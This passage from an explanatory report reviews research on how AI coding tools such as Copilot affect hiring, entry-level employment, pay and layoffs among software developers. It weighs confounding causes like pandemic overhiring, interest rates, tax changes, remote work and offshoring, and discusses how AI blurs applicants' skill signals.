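There is less evidence from other countries. Crane and Soto cite *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 study of workers in Denmark, which found little sign that using generative AI had changed people's pay or employment. The study predates most of the agents now in use.

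### Hiring at firms that buy Copilot

Comparing firms that use AI coding tools with firms that don't can be misleading, because growing firms are more likely to buy the tools. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* links Copilot to a 3–5% higher chance of hiring software engineers in a given month, mostly at entry level. Raymond and Dillon also found that firms had 1.8% more software engineers after adopting Copilot, but those firms were already growing.

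To get around this, Raymond and Dillon studied 5,425 large firms headquartered in the Americas or Europe, 62% of them in the United States. All of them already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing code that contains no AI. Each firm's contract had a review date set before GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023. The review gave GitHub a chance to sell Copilot, so firms with earlier dates tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with their hiring plans.

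A year after the review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot and were hiring about 8% fewer technical staff. If the whole drop came from the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, those firms cut technical hiring by about 36%. The 36% estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 3% to 65%.

The drop was in software engineering, where hiring fell by about 35%. Hiring for systems and infrastructure jobs, which involve less coding, didn't detectably change. Neither did hiring of accountants and financial analysts, whose jobs AI also affects but Copilot does not. Junior software engineers saw the largest fall, about 45%, with an interval from 1% to 85%.

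Raymond and Dillon found no change in how many people left, and none in the total number of technical staff after a year. Both results are consistent with a drop in hiring. A firm with 100 technical staff that normally hires 20 a year would be about seven people short after a year if it hired 36% fewer. But only about one in five firms adopted Copilot because of the review, so the average shortfall across all such firms would be one or two people, which is hard to detect. Chen and Stratton likewise found no significant change in employment at their 718 firms.

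The people these firms didn't hire may have found jobs at other firms, so a 36% drop at some firms doesn't mean a 36% drop across the industry. Most of the effects date from 2023 and 2024, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### Entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence on beginners is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an analysis of records from the payroll company ADP that began in 2025. The August 2026 version follows between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much language models could speed up their tasks. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service staff.

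Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4% over the period, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

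The number of young workers fell because companies hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones.

The age pattern also holds among software developers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated in July 2026, shows large employment declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next age groups, and growth for older ones. In a newsletter summarising the 2025 version of the research, Sivan puts the fall for the youngest developers at 20% between October 2022 and July 2025.

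Other sources also point to fewer openings for beginners. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) followed 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it found fewer people entering junior roles, and a study of US government records reached a similar result. Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) reports that the entry-level share of software jobs fell from 43% to 28%. The number of entry-level jobs probably fell too, because if it had stayed the same, senior jobs would have had to nearly double to lower the share that much.

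The size of the gap depends partly on ADP's customers, who aren't typical of all employers. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones from 2022 to 2024. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap was only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agree much better for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, so it matters less for developers than for young workers in general. The fixed sample also leaves out new firms, where some beginners may be working.

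Unemployment figures don't show the same pattern. The unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points from 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because the rates cover workers of all ages, and those aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the Stanford dashboard's sample. A graduate who can't get a first job as a developer may also take another job or stay at university rather than be unemployed.

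### Pay

So far, the adjustment has mostly been in jobs rather than pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Their data leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income, so total pay could have fallen without appearing in the figures.

Average pay can also mislead when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a team has five juniors on $80,000 and five seniors on $150,000, an average of $115,000. If three juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $130,000, although nobody has had a raise. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average pay after 2022, but they warn that this effect could hide a change.

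Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at workers who stayed with the same employer and workers who had just started. Among those who stayed, pay rose somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young workers had no clear relation to AI. After ChatGPT's release, pay rose somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones, though the difference later shrank. Companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, or fewer people may have wanted the jobs.

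Employers rarely cut pay quickly, so pay may respond later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research by Autor and Thompson on how the effect depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If AI does the simple parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, and pay can rise even as the number of jobs falls. If it does the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay can fall. AI may be taking over some of both the simple and expert parts of developers' work.

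### Other causes

AI coding tools spread just as several other changes reduced demand for developers. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of the tools from those of the other changes, mainly by checking whether the pattern remains after accounting for another cause.

Some companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Employment at US software publishers grew by 8.8% a year before the pandemic and by 10.4% a year from February 2020 to October 2022, then stopped growing. Crane and Soto found that total employment in the industries with the most coders is now about where its pre-pandemic growth would predict. Their benchmark accounts for industry-wide slowdowns, but if software firms had hired too many programmers in particular, the correction would look like an effect of AI.

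Among young workers in the ADP data, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of the fall could therefore be a return to normal, but the other 17 went beyond that. The earlier gain had gone by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards. Frank and colleagues, whose study Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

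Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund projects that pay off only years later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used older research on how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates than others, such as construction. But that research relies on rate changes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect on office work.

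Tax rules also changed in 2022. US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, and had to spread the cost of work done in the US over five years. A company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers would have made no money, but it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year and would owe tax on at least $800,000. Crane and Soto report that studies disagree on whether the rule reduced research spending. Their own estimate for coders was almost as large in industries with few coders, where the rule should matter less.

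Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated their analysis without technology companies, which the tax rule and the end of the hiring boom should have hurt most. The gap for young workers shrank only from 19.3 to 16.6 points, so the technology industry's problems probably don't explain the general pattern. The comparison doesn't show how much those problems contributed to the fall in young developers' jobs, which the researchers attribute to several causes.

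The next table compares employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed occupations, and shows how the gap changes after adjusting for features of each occupation. The data come from firms with records since 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
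| All three | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Allowing for education changes the estimate most. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. In that case the smaller figure, which allows for education, is closer to the effect of AI. But AI may do best at what universities teach, and then allowing for education would remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range.

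Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less from colleagues they rarely see. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work and found that it explained little of the link. The first study relied on online profiles and job advertisements, the second on payroll records, and nobody has settled which data are better.

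Offshoring is the hardest cause to rule out for developers. If a US bank moves its programmers' jobs to India but keeps its other staff, the share of coders in US banking falls, and Crane and Soto's method would count this as a shock specific to coding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers also fell behind in exposed occupations that people can't do remotely, such as reception work, which offshoring should affect less. But that test doesn't cover programming, which is easy to do from another country. Raymond and Dillon have staff records from around the world, so a job that moved abroad within the same firm would probably still count as a hire, but work that went to an outside contractor would not.

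The timing gives some support to an AI effect, at least from 2024. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, including its borrowing costs. With this comparison, the decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. They later found that these estimates are sensitive to how they process the data.

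Young workers fared worst in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to Claude, not in those where people mainly use it to learn or to improve their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that difference.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Company announcements give a different impression from the hiring data. Coinbase and Meta both linked job cuts to AI, though Coinbase also blamed a weak crypto market. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made those jobs unnecessary. Outsiders can't check that explanation without knowing which tasks AI took over.

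Crane and Soto point out that a company can also respond to AI before AI does any of the work. Hiring someone and later dismissing them costs money, so if managers expect agents to take over part of a job within two years, leaving a vacancy empty may be cheaper than filling it. A firm that does this reduces jobs because of AI, but its current staff may be no more productive than before. If the agents turn out worse than expected, it will have to start hiring again.

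The payroll data don't show a wave of layoffs. Separation rates, which count both resignations and job losses, have fallen since 2022 at every level of exposure to AI. But total departures can fall while layoffs rise if resignations fall by more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. That is a reason to examine layoff announcements case by case, but not to treat the headline numbers as counts of jobs that AI replaced.

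### When good code proves less

AI could also reduce entry-level hiring by making applicants harder to judge, even if it did none of the work of entry-level jobs. A beginner has no work history, so an employer relies on evidence such as a code sample, a public project or a well-written letter. These help only if weak applicants find them hard to produce.

Suppose 100 people apply for a junior job and 20 of them would do it well. Before AI, 18 of the 20 send in good code, and so do 16 of the other 80. An applicant who sends in good code then has a 53% chance of being someone who would do the job well. With AI, 19 of the 20 send in good code, but so do 56 of the others, and the chance falls to 25%, only slightly better than the 20% chance for an applicant picked at random.

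The company can interview every applicant who submits a good sample. If each interview takes a senior developer three hours, finding a good candidate used to take about 5.7 hours and now takes 11.8. Experienced applicants are easier to assess because former colleagues can vouch for them, so most of the extra time goes to assessing beginners.

Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, looked for signs of this among developers working on US companies' open-source projects. AI had learned some programming languages, such as Python, better than others, so Ye compared developers who mainly used those languages with the rest, before and after Copilot's launch in June 2022. Coding activity rose about 9% more for senior developers than for juniors, who put their effort into more original projects instead.

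Ye's explanation is that juniors need to impress future employers, and ordinary code no longer impresses them. Moves between companies support this. Among juniors who changed employers, those with more inventive work tended to get a more senior job, while those who mainly wrote code tended to get a less senior one. Ye found no such pattern in moves within a company, where managers already know their workers' abilities. The study covers public projects, where developers contribute partly to show their skills, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

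Ye also cites an experiment, using written pitches rather than code, in which AI made evaluators about 4–9% worse at recognising real expertise. Amazon has banned applicants from using AI in interviews because the company couldn't assess them accurately. But interviews under the ban test how well people work without a tool they will use every day on the job. A company could instead let candidates use an agent and ask them to explain and correct its output. This is closer to the work and harder to fake, though it still takes a senior developer's time.
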